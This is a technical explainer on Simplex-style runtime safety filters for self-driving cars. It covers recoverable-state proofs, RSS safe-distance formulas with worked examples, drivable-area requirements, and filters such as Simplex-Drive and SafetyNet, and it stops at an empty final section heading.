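# Runtime safety filters for self-driving cars: Simplex-style architectures, what they guarantee and where they stop

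## What the Simplex architecture is and why self-driving cars use it

A runtime safety filter checks each action a self-driving car's software proposes while the car is moving, and blocks, corrects or replaces any action that fails the check. The Simplex architecture is the classic design for such a filter. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and adds a monitor that switches between them. Computer scientists developed it in the 1990s for industrial control. It suits self-driving cars because its safety argument does not depend on how the capable controller works, so that controller can be a neural network.

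### A planner that nobody can verify

In a self-driving car, the capable controller is a learned planner, which is software trained on data to propose a manoeuvre, a trajectory or a command. Such planners can drive well on average, but that is weak evidence of how they will behave in the rare situations where someone gets hurt.

Testing and formal verification could in principle show whether a learned planner is safe, but neither is sufficient in practice. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that demonstrating sufficient reliability would take a prohibitive number of tests, and that cars will still encounter conditions that nobody foresaw. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case, but most proof methods for neural networks cannot handle models with millions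 or billions of parameters.

The faults that remain can be odd. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which changing a single pixel, too slightly for a person to notice, drastically altered a network's output. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adds objects that were absent from the training data, printed patches that an attacker puts up in the street, and late outputs, since the hardware that runs neural networks favours average speed over worst-case speed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned pipelines as out of reach. It proposes separating capability from authority, so that the learned part supplies the driving skill but its proposals are carried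 out only while an independent check holds.

### Four levels of decision on one street

The level of a decision determines what such a check can examine. For example, a car is taking a passenger to a hospital, with a stop at a pharmacy on the way. On a narrow two-lane street, a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, and a cyclist is coming the other way.

Self-driving software makes decisions at four levels. At the top level, mission and route, it chooses the streets and the order of the stops. At the manoeuvre level, it decides whether to wait behind a van or pull out around it, and whether to let a cyclist go first. At the trajectory level, it sets the exact curve around the van and the speed at each point over the next few seconds. At the bottom level, it sends steering and braking commands many times a second to follow that curve. A learned planner may cover one or several of these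 levels.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses a coarser split, into a mission layer and a platform layer. Most safety filters for cars work on the platform layer. They typically check the distance to an obstacle, the time left before a collision at current speeds, and the distance to the edge of the road. A car that rounds the van with a metre to spare can pass all three checks even if it has already driven past the pharmacy.

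### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex was developed to let engineers change the software of an industrial plant that has to keep running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to improve a factory's yield. The line manager did not want it, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought down the whole process. The standard protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help. An upgrade to a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, and if engineers upgrade the majority, a bug in the new code makes the plant fail.

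The Simplex architecture lets the redundant parts differ. The backup controller has to meet only the safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask keeps passengers alive but is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin. In a demonstration on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, then applied the architecture to a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

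Lui Sha, a co-author of both works, generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in slides of the same title. The slides use sorting as a toy example. Suppose programmers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort makes one quick pass and changes nothing. If quicksort left the items in the wrong order, bubble sort corrects it. The list ends up sorted either way, and usually quickly.

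The paper also uses a small model to explain why a simple core tends to be more reliable than a vote among complex versions. It sets the reliability of a program over a time t at exp(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent developing it and k is a constant. Halving the complexity therefore raises reliability as much as doubling the effort. If 10 units of effort are available and k, C and t are all 1, one team using all the effort reaches a reliability of about 0.90. Three teams with a third of the effort each reach 0.74, and a two-out-of-three vote among their programs reaches only 0.83. Voting is more reliable when the total effort is large enough, but the model favors voting by assuming that the three programs fail independently.

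Foo gives the Boeing 777 as a working example, with a sophisticated new primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. The slides already list neural networks among the technologies for the high-performance controller.

### Three parts and the recoverable state

In a car, the three parts are the learned planner, the fallback controller and the monitor. The fallback controller does very little, sometimes only braking to a stop, and engineers prove that it does this safely. Many papers call it the baseline controller and call the monitor the decision module. Musau and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can intervene.

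The monitor has to check whether the car is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe. If it waited for a safety rule to be broken, it would always act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can save it. Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback controller. One that can steer around an obstacle can rescue the car from some states in which one that only brakes cannot.

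*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) works out the simplest case, a rover whose fallback is full braking. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state is recoverable if that distance is shorter than the gap to the nearest obstacle.

Suppose the car is travelling behind the van at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), with a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so at a gap of 10.8 metres it is in a recoverable state. If the learned planner's next command is to hold this speed for another tenth of a second, the car would cover one metre and end up 9.8 metres from the van, too close to stop. The monitor has to reject that command now, even though the current state is recoverable and the car would not hit the van in the next tenth of a second.

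### The argument for safety

Recoverable states let us prove safety by induction. If a property holds at the start and every step preserves it, it always holds. Phan and colleagues write f(s, a) for the state one time step after action a is taken in state s. Let R be the set of recoverable states. R contains no unsafe state, and whenever the fallback controller acts in a state in R, the next state is also in R. The only requirement on the monitor is that it switches to the fallback if f(s, a) lies outside R. The proof is as follows.

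1. The car starts in a state in R.
2. The learned planner proposes an action a. If the monitor accepts it, f(s, a) is in R, because otherwise the monitor would have switched.
3. If the monitor switches, the fallback controller acts from a state in R, and the next state is again in R.
4. In both cases the car is in R at the next step, where the same reasoning applies. Since R contains no unsafe state, the car never enters one.

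Bansal and colleagues prove a similar result for a design in which the learned layer gets a second try before the fallback acts. Their theorem assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, that the car starts inside the safe region, and that a safe action is always available there. These conditions must hold at every step, so an accepted action must also leave the car in a state from which it can recover.

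The proof uses the learned planner only as the source of a, so the planner could be a neural network, a random number generator or a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with an example involving a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system based on the same principle detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

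Simplex lets engineers retrain or replace a self-driving car's planner without repeating the proof, and a larger planner does not make the proof harder. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller behind a filter. This is because the induction proves that the car stays safe but not that it makes progress. A monitor that always chose the fallback would satisfy the whole proof, as Musau and colleagues remark of Simplex designs in general, but the car would never get past the van.

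### What the proof takes for granted

The proof doesn't require knowledge of the planner, but it does depend on several facts about the car, the street and the filter itself. First, f has to describe the real vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees from a model become invalid where reality deviates from it significantly. If the street is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop behind the van, and a monitor that assumes 10 metres will approve actions that end in a crash. Engineers can calculate with a range of possible decelerations, but the car must then keep larger gaps on dry days too, unless it can tell wet from dry. The brakes also have to work. If the fallback can only brake, a brake failure leaves hardly any recoverable states while the car is moving.

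Accurate sensing is harder to guarantee. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system, but acknowledge that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation from Sha's group, Crenshaw notes that Simplex could not have kept the early pendulum stable with a faulty sensor. Cars have a further problem that the pendulum did not, because they often use a neural network to detect obstacles. If the monitor relies on the same network that missed the cyclist, it will classify the path around the van as clear.

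The safety proof also needs some limit on what other road users do. Musau and colleagues, who built a Simplex filter for a one-tenth-scale racing car, assume that an opposing car holds its speed and direction over a short horizon, but a cyclist may change both. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van three metres ahead of a car that needs ten metres to stop, the car has left the recoverable states through no action of its planner. Formal rules such as RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) are an attempt to define a limit on others' behaviour.

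Finally, the monitor and the fallback controller must be correct and run on time. Sha and colleagues suggested in 1995 that the safety software should have priority on the processor, so that a runaway application could not take the processor time it needed. Thirty years later, for much the same reason, Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions of a small rover in two isolated virtual machines on a single chip. Engineers have more control over this premise than over the others. The premises about sensing and other people are the hardest to carry over from the laboratory to the street, because a laboratory pendulum has no traffic around it and nothing hidden from its sensors.

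### Switching, rejecting and correcting

In a strict Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control from the learned planner to the fallback controller. A filter can instead reject a new plan before the car starts it, keeping the car on an earlier fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a lasting safe state. It can also correct a command, changing the steering or braking only as much as needed to keep the car recoverable.

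The induction also holds for all three as long as the filter allows only actions that leave the car in a recoverable state. The three differ in how much of the planner's driving they keep when they intervene. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining them by restricting single actions when a violation is local and transferring control fully when the filter's assumptions begin to fail.

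## Stating what the filter must guarantee

The induction behind a Simplex filter works for any definition of "unsafe", so the filter guarantees only that the car avoids what its engineers define as unsafe. They must turn "do not crash" into a condition that a monitor can evaluate many times a second from measured positions and speeds.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) translates "never cause a collision in traffic" into signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. "Cause" has no clear definition there because it depends on who is liable, so the paper replaces it with "be in". "Never" has to refer to a definite period, so the paper adds a time horizon. The resulting formula, □_I φ, means that φ holds at every moment of the interval I. Here φ stands for "collision-free",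 which a program can evaluate by testing whether the car's outline overlaps any other object. The formula is exact, but no car in traffic can guarantee it, because "be in" also covers collisions the car did not cause.

### Three meanings of collision safety

Taken literally, the formula forbids every collision, whoever is to blame. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains why this is unattainable. A car surrounded by others on a highway cannot escape if one of them steers into it. A rule against entering such positions would keep the car in the parking lot, because they arise on every highway with more than two lanes. In the terms of the Simplex proof, hardly any state in traffic is recoverable if other drivers may do anything physically possible.

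A weaker requirement forbids only collisions that the car causes, so it needs a definition of "cause". *REFINE* (2022), a method for planning trajectories, holds the car at fault only for collisions that happen while it is moving. This sensibly excuses a parked car that somebody runs into, but it also excuses a car that brakes to a halt on a motorway just in front of a lorry. The method allows a stricter variant in which the car must leave the vehicles around it enough time to stop. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds that, under any definition based on blame, a driver who follows the policy must never be blamed, and at least one party must be blamed for every accident. Without the second condition, a policy that prevents nothing would pass, because nobody would ever be blamed.

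Legal safety uses traffic law to determine which behaviour by other road users the car must handle safely. *A legal safety concept for highly automated driving on highways* (Vanholme, Gruyer and colleagues, 2011) proposed it as safety on the condition that all road users respect the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies it to city traffic, requiring that the car never cause an accident, whatever others do within the rules. Despite the name, this requirement is about collisions. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction does not violate it, because it causes no accident. Formalised traffic rules are a separate matter.

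The second and third meanings can lead to different verdicts on the same crash. Suppose a driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared because a child has run into the road, and the car behind hits her car. Her braking was lawful, so the following car was not legally safe, but it was not at fault under a definition that lets drivers assume nobody brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared.

### The safe distance in one lane

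Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and their paper introduced RSS, a definition of fault in mathematical form. It interprets the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Five informal rules underlie it:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
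4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule needs a minimum safe distance. Time to collision, the gap divided by the difference in speed, is a poor basis for it. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind one at 9.99. With a gap of three centimetres, the time to collision is three seconds, so an emergency braking system that acts at two seconds would do nothing. The gap is still dangerous because the front car might brake.

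RSS therefore calculates the gap from the worst braking that the rear car has to expect. The rear car drives at speed v and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that RSS assumes of it. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min. Four distances follow:

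- vρ is how far the rear car travels during the response time at its original speed.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers because it accelerates.
- (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then.
- v_f²/(2b_max) is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use.

The first three add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and subtracting the fourth gives the required gap:

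d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

The maximum with zero covers cases in which the subtraction gives a negative number, for instance when the front car is much faster.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared.

| Distance in metres | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the original speed | 10.0 | 20.0 |
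| Extra from acceleration | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Required gap | 43.2 | 62.6 |

With the slower response, the car covers 10 metres in the additional half second. It also has time to speed up, which lengthens the braking distance by another 8 metres.

### The proper response and the lemma

RSS pairs the distance with a proper response, which is what a car must do once the gap becomes too short. The rear car's acceleration during the response time must not exceed a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is too short. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

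Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, state the guarantee as a conditional safety lemma. If the gap is larger than a distance d when the proper response starts, no collision happens while the response runs.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the proof. In the worst case, which the formula assumes, the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and the front car brakes at b_max from the start. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, the front car slows down faster once the two cars have the same speed, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula keeps it positive at both. In the half-second example, the front car stops after 25 metres and the rear car after 68.2, so a starting gap of just over 43.2 metres is enough.

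In a Simplex architecture, the monitor tests P and the fallback controller carries out α. P describes the recoverable states for a fallback that brakes at b_min behind another car. The monitor must switch to the fallback before P becomes false. Eberhart and colleagues also use a goal-aware version of RSS, in which the response must reach a chosen stopping place as well.

For traffic on several lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. For two vehicles approaching each other, such as a car pulling out around a van and an oncoming cyclist, the required gap is the sum of their stopping distances. A car with many neighbours can calculate an acceleration limit for each and apply the strictest. This works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a seemingly helpful extra rule, that a front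 car should speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind, would break this method, because a car between two others might then have to accelerate and brake at once.

### Who sets the parameters

A car can measure the speeds and the gap, but somebody has to choose ρ, a, b_min and b_max. Choosing b_max is the most awkward because it depends on the brakes of another driver's car. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that to rule out every rear-end crash, an automated car would have to assume that any car ahead could brake like a race car. This would be safe but would slow traffic and annoy other drivers.

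If b_max is infinite, the car treats every vehicle in front as stationary, and the required gap in the half-second example grows from 43 to 68 metres. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second, each keeping exactly the required gap, carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the 43-metre gap and 980 with the 68-metre gap.

Setting b_max too low makes the required gap too short. With b_max at 6 m/s², the required gap is only 35 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes no harder than RSS requires, the rear car will hit it at about 8 metres per second. This crash doesn't contradict the lemma, which assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

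Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to fix these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. They would allow different values for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. Until then, researchers choose their own. Hasuo quotes a set with a response time of 0.3 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a response time of 0.6 seconds, a = 5, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8, with b_min chosen to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 kilometres per hour, the rule gives 50 metres and these values give about 48. For two cars at 20 metres per second, Hasuo's set requires 34 metres and the second set 32, compared with 43 in the example above.

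Papers define b_min differently. Hasuo defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, so a car can usually brake harder if it has to. Other papers define it as the hardest braking that the car can be sure of achieving, in which case the car may not be able to brake any harder.

### Criticisms and replies

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the most detailed criticism. Weast worked at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, and Intel supported the research, so the paper resembles an invited review. The paper confirms the distance formula for common situations, but its main concern is that b_min and b_max are not constants.

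How hard a car can brake depends on its tyres, the slope, the temperature of its brakes and the road surface. In a bend, the tyres also need some of their grip for turning. An average value for the road is of limited use because braking depends on the surface under each tyre as the car brakes. The front car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculate required gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. When both brake well, the required gap is typically about 40 metres.

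Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, but now the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. The rear car needs less distance to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But during a response time of half a second, the rear car speeds up while the front car slows down. Without a gap of 2.4 metres, the rear car will hit the front car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases. The original proof is valid under its assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max, but that assumption may not hold for a filter that measures braking ability on the road.

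Measurement error is harder to correct for. A filter can add two metres to the required gap if its distance sensor is never wrong by more than two metres. But sensor errors follow a probability distribution, and there is always some chance of a run of bad readings. Hasuo cites work that makes RSS rules tolerant of perception errors. These rules still need a bound on the error, and there is no obvious bound for a neural network that may miss a vehicle completely.

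Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small domains, such as "flat and dry" or "steep and possibly icy". Engineers prove safety within each domain using its own worst case, and the car selects the domain it is in. Near a bridge in almost freezing weather, it would select one that allows for ice even if it has not detected any. The car can then keep shorter gaps on good roads, but the guarantee now depends on selecting the right domain. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, and they leave the mathematics of changing domains to future work. Still, engineers can test whether the car identifies icy roads correctly, and a single worst case for all roads would require gaps so long that nobody would want the car.

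*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles, instead estimates acceleration and braking limits from how the surrounding traffic has recently moved. These limits are more realistic on average, but they are a weak basis for a guarantee because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still make an emergency stop.

Other critics object to the form of RSS. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that its rules are not formalised in logic, so one cannot derive their consequences. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, make a similar complaint and add that RSS relies on other people's common sense, which may fail. Later work has answered much of the objection about formalisation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to formalise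 the rules for driving in one lane and prove that they prevent collisions. Eberhart and colleagues did the same for switching between controllers.

The second objection also applies to the alternative. Pek and Althoff check a trajectory against every lawful movement of other road users, but people also break the law. Their predictions adjust when a particular road user misbehaves, and they argue that any remaining collision would prove that somebody else broke the rules. Such proof would be useful in court but would not prevent the collision. Mobileye's researchers concede in *Vision Zero* that accidents can still happen if a car fails to follow RSS because of faulty hardware, a sensing error, a software bug or an act of God. They estimate that such failures would occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, but offer no measurement to support the figure.

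### Staying on the drivable area

A car can keep every RSS distance and still leave the road, so the second platform-level requirement is drivable-area compliance, which means that the car's whole footprint must stay inside the permitted surface. Pek and Althoff write occ(x) for the footprint, the set of points on the ground that the car occupies in state x. If D is the permitted surface, occ(x(t)) must be a subset of D for every time t in the period considered. Zhao and colleagues express a lane-boundary violation in the same way, as at least one point that is inside the car's footprint and outside the boundary.

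The guarantee must cover the car's whole footprint because a corner can leave the road while the centre is still on it. A car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide needs 0.95 metres between its centre and the kerb when it is parallel to the kerb, and 1.35 metres when it is turned by 10 degrees. The guarantee must also hold at all times. If the filter tests the position only every half second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between tests, so the trajectory checker has to compute containment for the whole movement.

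Engineers also have to decide what belongs to D. It contains the surface where the car is physically able and allowed to drive, so it excludes a paved footpath. If a van blocks one lane of a two-lane street, D has to include part of the oncoming lane, or the car cannot pass the van. If a solid line forbids crossing, D excludes that part. D therefore depends on the map and the road markings, and an error in either makes the guarantee wrong even if the geometry is perfect.

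### When the two requirements conflict

Zhao and colleagues use a single formula to require that the car stay "collision-free and within road boundaries" for the next 25 seconds. The car may be unable to meet both requirements together even when it could meet either one alone.

A car follows another at 20 metres per second with a gap of 43.2 metres. A boulder falls onto the road, and the front car hits it and stops instantly. Koopman and colleagues list this case among the violations of RSS assumptions. The road is slippery, so the rear car cannot brake or steer at more than 4 metres per second squared. After its response time, it has 33 metres left and needs 58 to stop. If it brakes in its lane, it crashes at about 14 metres per second. If it uses all its grip for steering, it can move 2 metres sideways within about 30 metres and miss the wreck. There is oncoming traffic on the left, so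 it can only do this by leaving the road on the right.

A filter with a separate monitor for each property would handle this badly. The collision monitor would find that the car could swerve, and the road monitor would find that it could brake in the lane. Both would report that the car can recover, although no single manoeuvre satisfies both properties. The filter has to look for one fallback manoeuvre that meets both requirements. If it does so at every step, the induction ensures that such a manoeuvre always exists, as long as the assumptions hold. The requirements conflict when something breaks those assumptions, as the boulder did.

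When a car cannot obey every rule, the requirement needs an order of priority. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a rule book that ranks rules in a hierarchy, so that a car may break a lower rule to avoid a collision. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes another method, which penalizes the planner for breaking a rule that allows exceptions. If avoiding collisions strictly outranks staying on the road, the planner will never accept a collision in order to stay on the road, but with penalties it could choose a minor bump over a long enough drive across the verge.

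The fifth rule of RSS favours the swerve, provided that it does not cause another accident. Its definition of a legal evasive manoeuvre limits acceleration and protects other road users, but sets no condition about the edge of the road. A 2021 amendment to German law, which Zhao and colleagues quote, requires automated vehicles to give human life the highest priority when some damage is unavoidable, and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. This also supports swerving onto an empty verge. If people are standing there, the swerve would endanger life too, so the car must detect them before it can rank the options. A filter whose fallback can only brake cannot make this choice, and will hit the wreck even when swerving would be the better option.

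## Switching from the learned planner to a fallback controller

When the monitor of a strict Simplex filter intervenes, the fallback controller has full control of the car until the monitor switches back to the learned planner. Safety depends mainly on the condition for switching to the fallback, while the condition for switching back largely determines whether the car makes useful progress and whether passengers would find the ride acceptable.

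### Simplex-Drive and velocity obstacles

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, a filter of this kind, and tests it on lane changes in dense traffic. Simplex-Drive's learned planner is a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to maximize its reward. A verified mode manager acts as the monitor. The fallback controller uses velocity obstacles, a geometric method for finding which velocities lead to a collision.

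A velocity obstacle is the set of car velocities that lead to a collision with another vehicle. Seen from above, the car can be treated as a point if the other vehicle is enlarged by the car's dimensions, so that the two vehicles touch exactly when the point reaches the edge of the enlarged shape. The two straight lines from the point that just graze this shape form a wedge. If the other vehicle is standing still, the car's velocity leads to a collision exactly when it points into the wedge. If the other vehicle is moving, the same is true of the car's velocity relative to it. The velocity obstacle is therefore the wedge shifted by the other vehicle's velocity.

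Suppose a car in the right lane drives at 20 metres per second. A second car drives at 15 metres per second in the left lane, with its centre 20 metres further ahead and 3.5 metres to the left. Both cars are 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide. The wedge contains all relative velocities that move the first car between 0.06 and 0.36 metres to the left for every metre it gains on the second. The first car gains 5 metres per second, so if it moves left at 1 metre per second, it shifts 0.2 metres for every metre gained. This relative velocity is inside the wedge, so the first car will hit the second car's rear after about three seconds. If the first car slows to 14 metres per second before moving left, it falls back relative to the second and can make the same sideways movement safely.

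Each nearby vehicle adds a wedge of velocities that would lead to a collision, and the fallback has to find a velocity outside all the wedges. If the other vehicles keep their velocities, a velocity outside every wedge stays outside, so the car can hold it indefinitely without a collision. A state is recoverable if the car can reach such a velocity without hitting anything on the way. In dense traffic, the wedges overlap and leave few velocities free, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback early. The calculation also has to include the road edge, since a velocity that avoids every vehicle may take the car into the kerb.

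Chen and colleagues give a formal proof that Simplex-Drive is correct. How much a proof about velocity obstacles guarantees on the road depends on how it treats other drivers, because the basic method assumes that they hold their speed and direction. If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one 5 metres behind the other, their relative velocity is zero. Zero is never inside a wedge, so the basic method detects no danger, although RSS required a gap of 43 metres at this speed in case the front car brakes. Recalculating the wedges many times a second doesn't help, because the rear car is already too close when the front car starts to brake. A fallback of this type therefore needs an additional margin for braking.

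Chen and colleagues (ICRA 2022) report that Simplex-Drive stayed safe throughout the simulated lane changes, even when the learned policy could have led the car out of the safe states, and did not sacrifice performance. Tsai and Hariri later adapted Simplex-Drive as a baseline for their mission tests. Wang, Kou and colleagues, whose team shares one member with Simplex-Drive's, describe a similar design in *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2022). They proved that their monitor's switching logic prevents collisions and tested it on highway scenarios in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the car remained reasonably efficient in light and heavy traffic. Because simulated drivers follow a model, a run without collisions is good evidence that the engineers implemented the switching logic correctly, but much weaker evidence that real drivers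 meet the proof's assumptions.

### Deciding one step ahead

Phan and colleagues list three ways to judge the planner's next command, which differ in how often they interrupt the planner unnecessarily.

The crudest switching rule ignores the planner's command. The monitor calculates how much safety margin the worst possible command could use up in one time step, and switches to the fallback whenever the remaining margin is smaller. The car in the earlier example is 10.8 metres behind the stopped van and travelling at 10 metres per second. Its fallback needs 10 metres to stop, so its margin is 0.8 metres. The worst command, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, would move the car 1 metre forward and add 0.6 metres to its stopping distance. The monitor therefore requires a margin of 1.6 metres, and switches to the fallback even if the planner is already braking.

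A monitor can instead simulate the actual command for one step. It would still reject a command to hold the speed, but accept one to brake at 3 metres per second squared, after which the car has 9.8 metres left and needs 9.4 to stop. This works if the model predicts a single outcome. If the road's grip is uncertain or the van might roll backwards, the monitor has to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in after the step, and switch if any of them is unrecoverable. Greater uncertainty in the model makes this set larger and false interventions more frequent.

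### Guarding planners that imitate people

A learned planner can also copy recorded human driving, an approach called imitation learning. This produces smooth, natural behaviour in ordinary traffic, but good drivers rarely get into near-crashes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one.

*RTA-IR* (2023) describes a filter for a planner trained by a form of generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish the planner's driving from the experts', and the planner improves until the network can't tell them apart. The monitor uses RSS to decide when to switch and chooses between two verifiable safety controllers. It returns control to the planner once it confirms that the situation is safe. In tests of one driving task at two traffic densities, the combination was safer and more efficient than the baseline method. Unlike the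 basic velocity obstacle, RSS allows for sudden braking by the car in front, but it requires much longer gaps.

Both of these filters are research designs. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put theirs on public roads in San Francisco. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division that had become part of Toyota's Woven Planet, and trained a neural network on 300 hours of expert driving from Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer checks each trajectory that the network produces:

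- Physical feasibility: acceleration, curvature and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, must stay within limits found in vehicle tests.
- Legality: the trajectory must not run a red light or stop sign, violate right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- Collisions: the car must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and must keep minimum distances in both space and time.

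If a trajectory fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane, some keeping a speed, some keeping a distance and some making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the network's trajectory. This departs from strict Simplex, because the planner's proposal still influences what the car does during an intervention. If the network's trajectory passes slightly too close to a parked car at 8 metres per second, the closest acceptable alternative may be to stay in the lane at roughly the same speed, whereas a fallback that only brakes would stop the car in the middle of the road.

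Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 80 hours of other recordings, with and without the rule-based layer. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95% and the ride became more comfortable, but passiveness, which means driving much more slowly than the human in the recording and falling behind, rose by 29.5%. The collision count includes any approach within 5 centimetres of a road boundary, an obstacle or another road user. Even so, the filtered planner had only five or six collisions in 80 hours of driving, assuming the recorded cars averaged 15 miles per hour and so covered 1,200 miles.

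With the safety layer, the planner still had one collision every 217 miles, so the layer does not provide the safety guarantees described in the paper. It checks trajectories against a prediction of what other road users will do, and the design does not bound the error of that prediction. The layer is better understood as a very effective set of sanity checks. It was effective partly because the planner alone was so poor, with a collision every 11 miles. More training data reduced collisions only slowly, so the layer accounted for most of the improvement.

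These figures are now out of date. In November 2021, Niendorf and Agon announced in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that the learned planner, with its rule-based layer, had become the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto, where safety drivers could still take over. As an example of what the layer guaranteed, they gave a minimum distance from a red light, in case the planner's trajectory would have stopped the car closer. That planner is no longer used, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same division of labour, in which a generative model produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them.

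### Switching back

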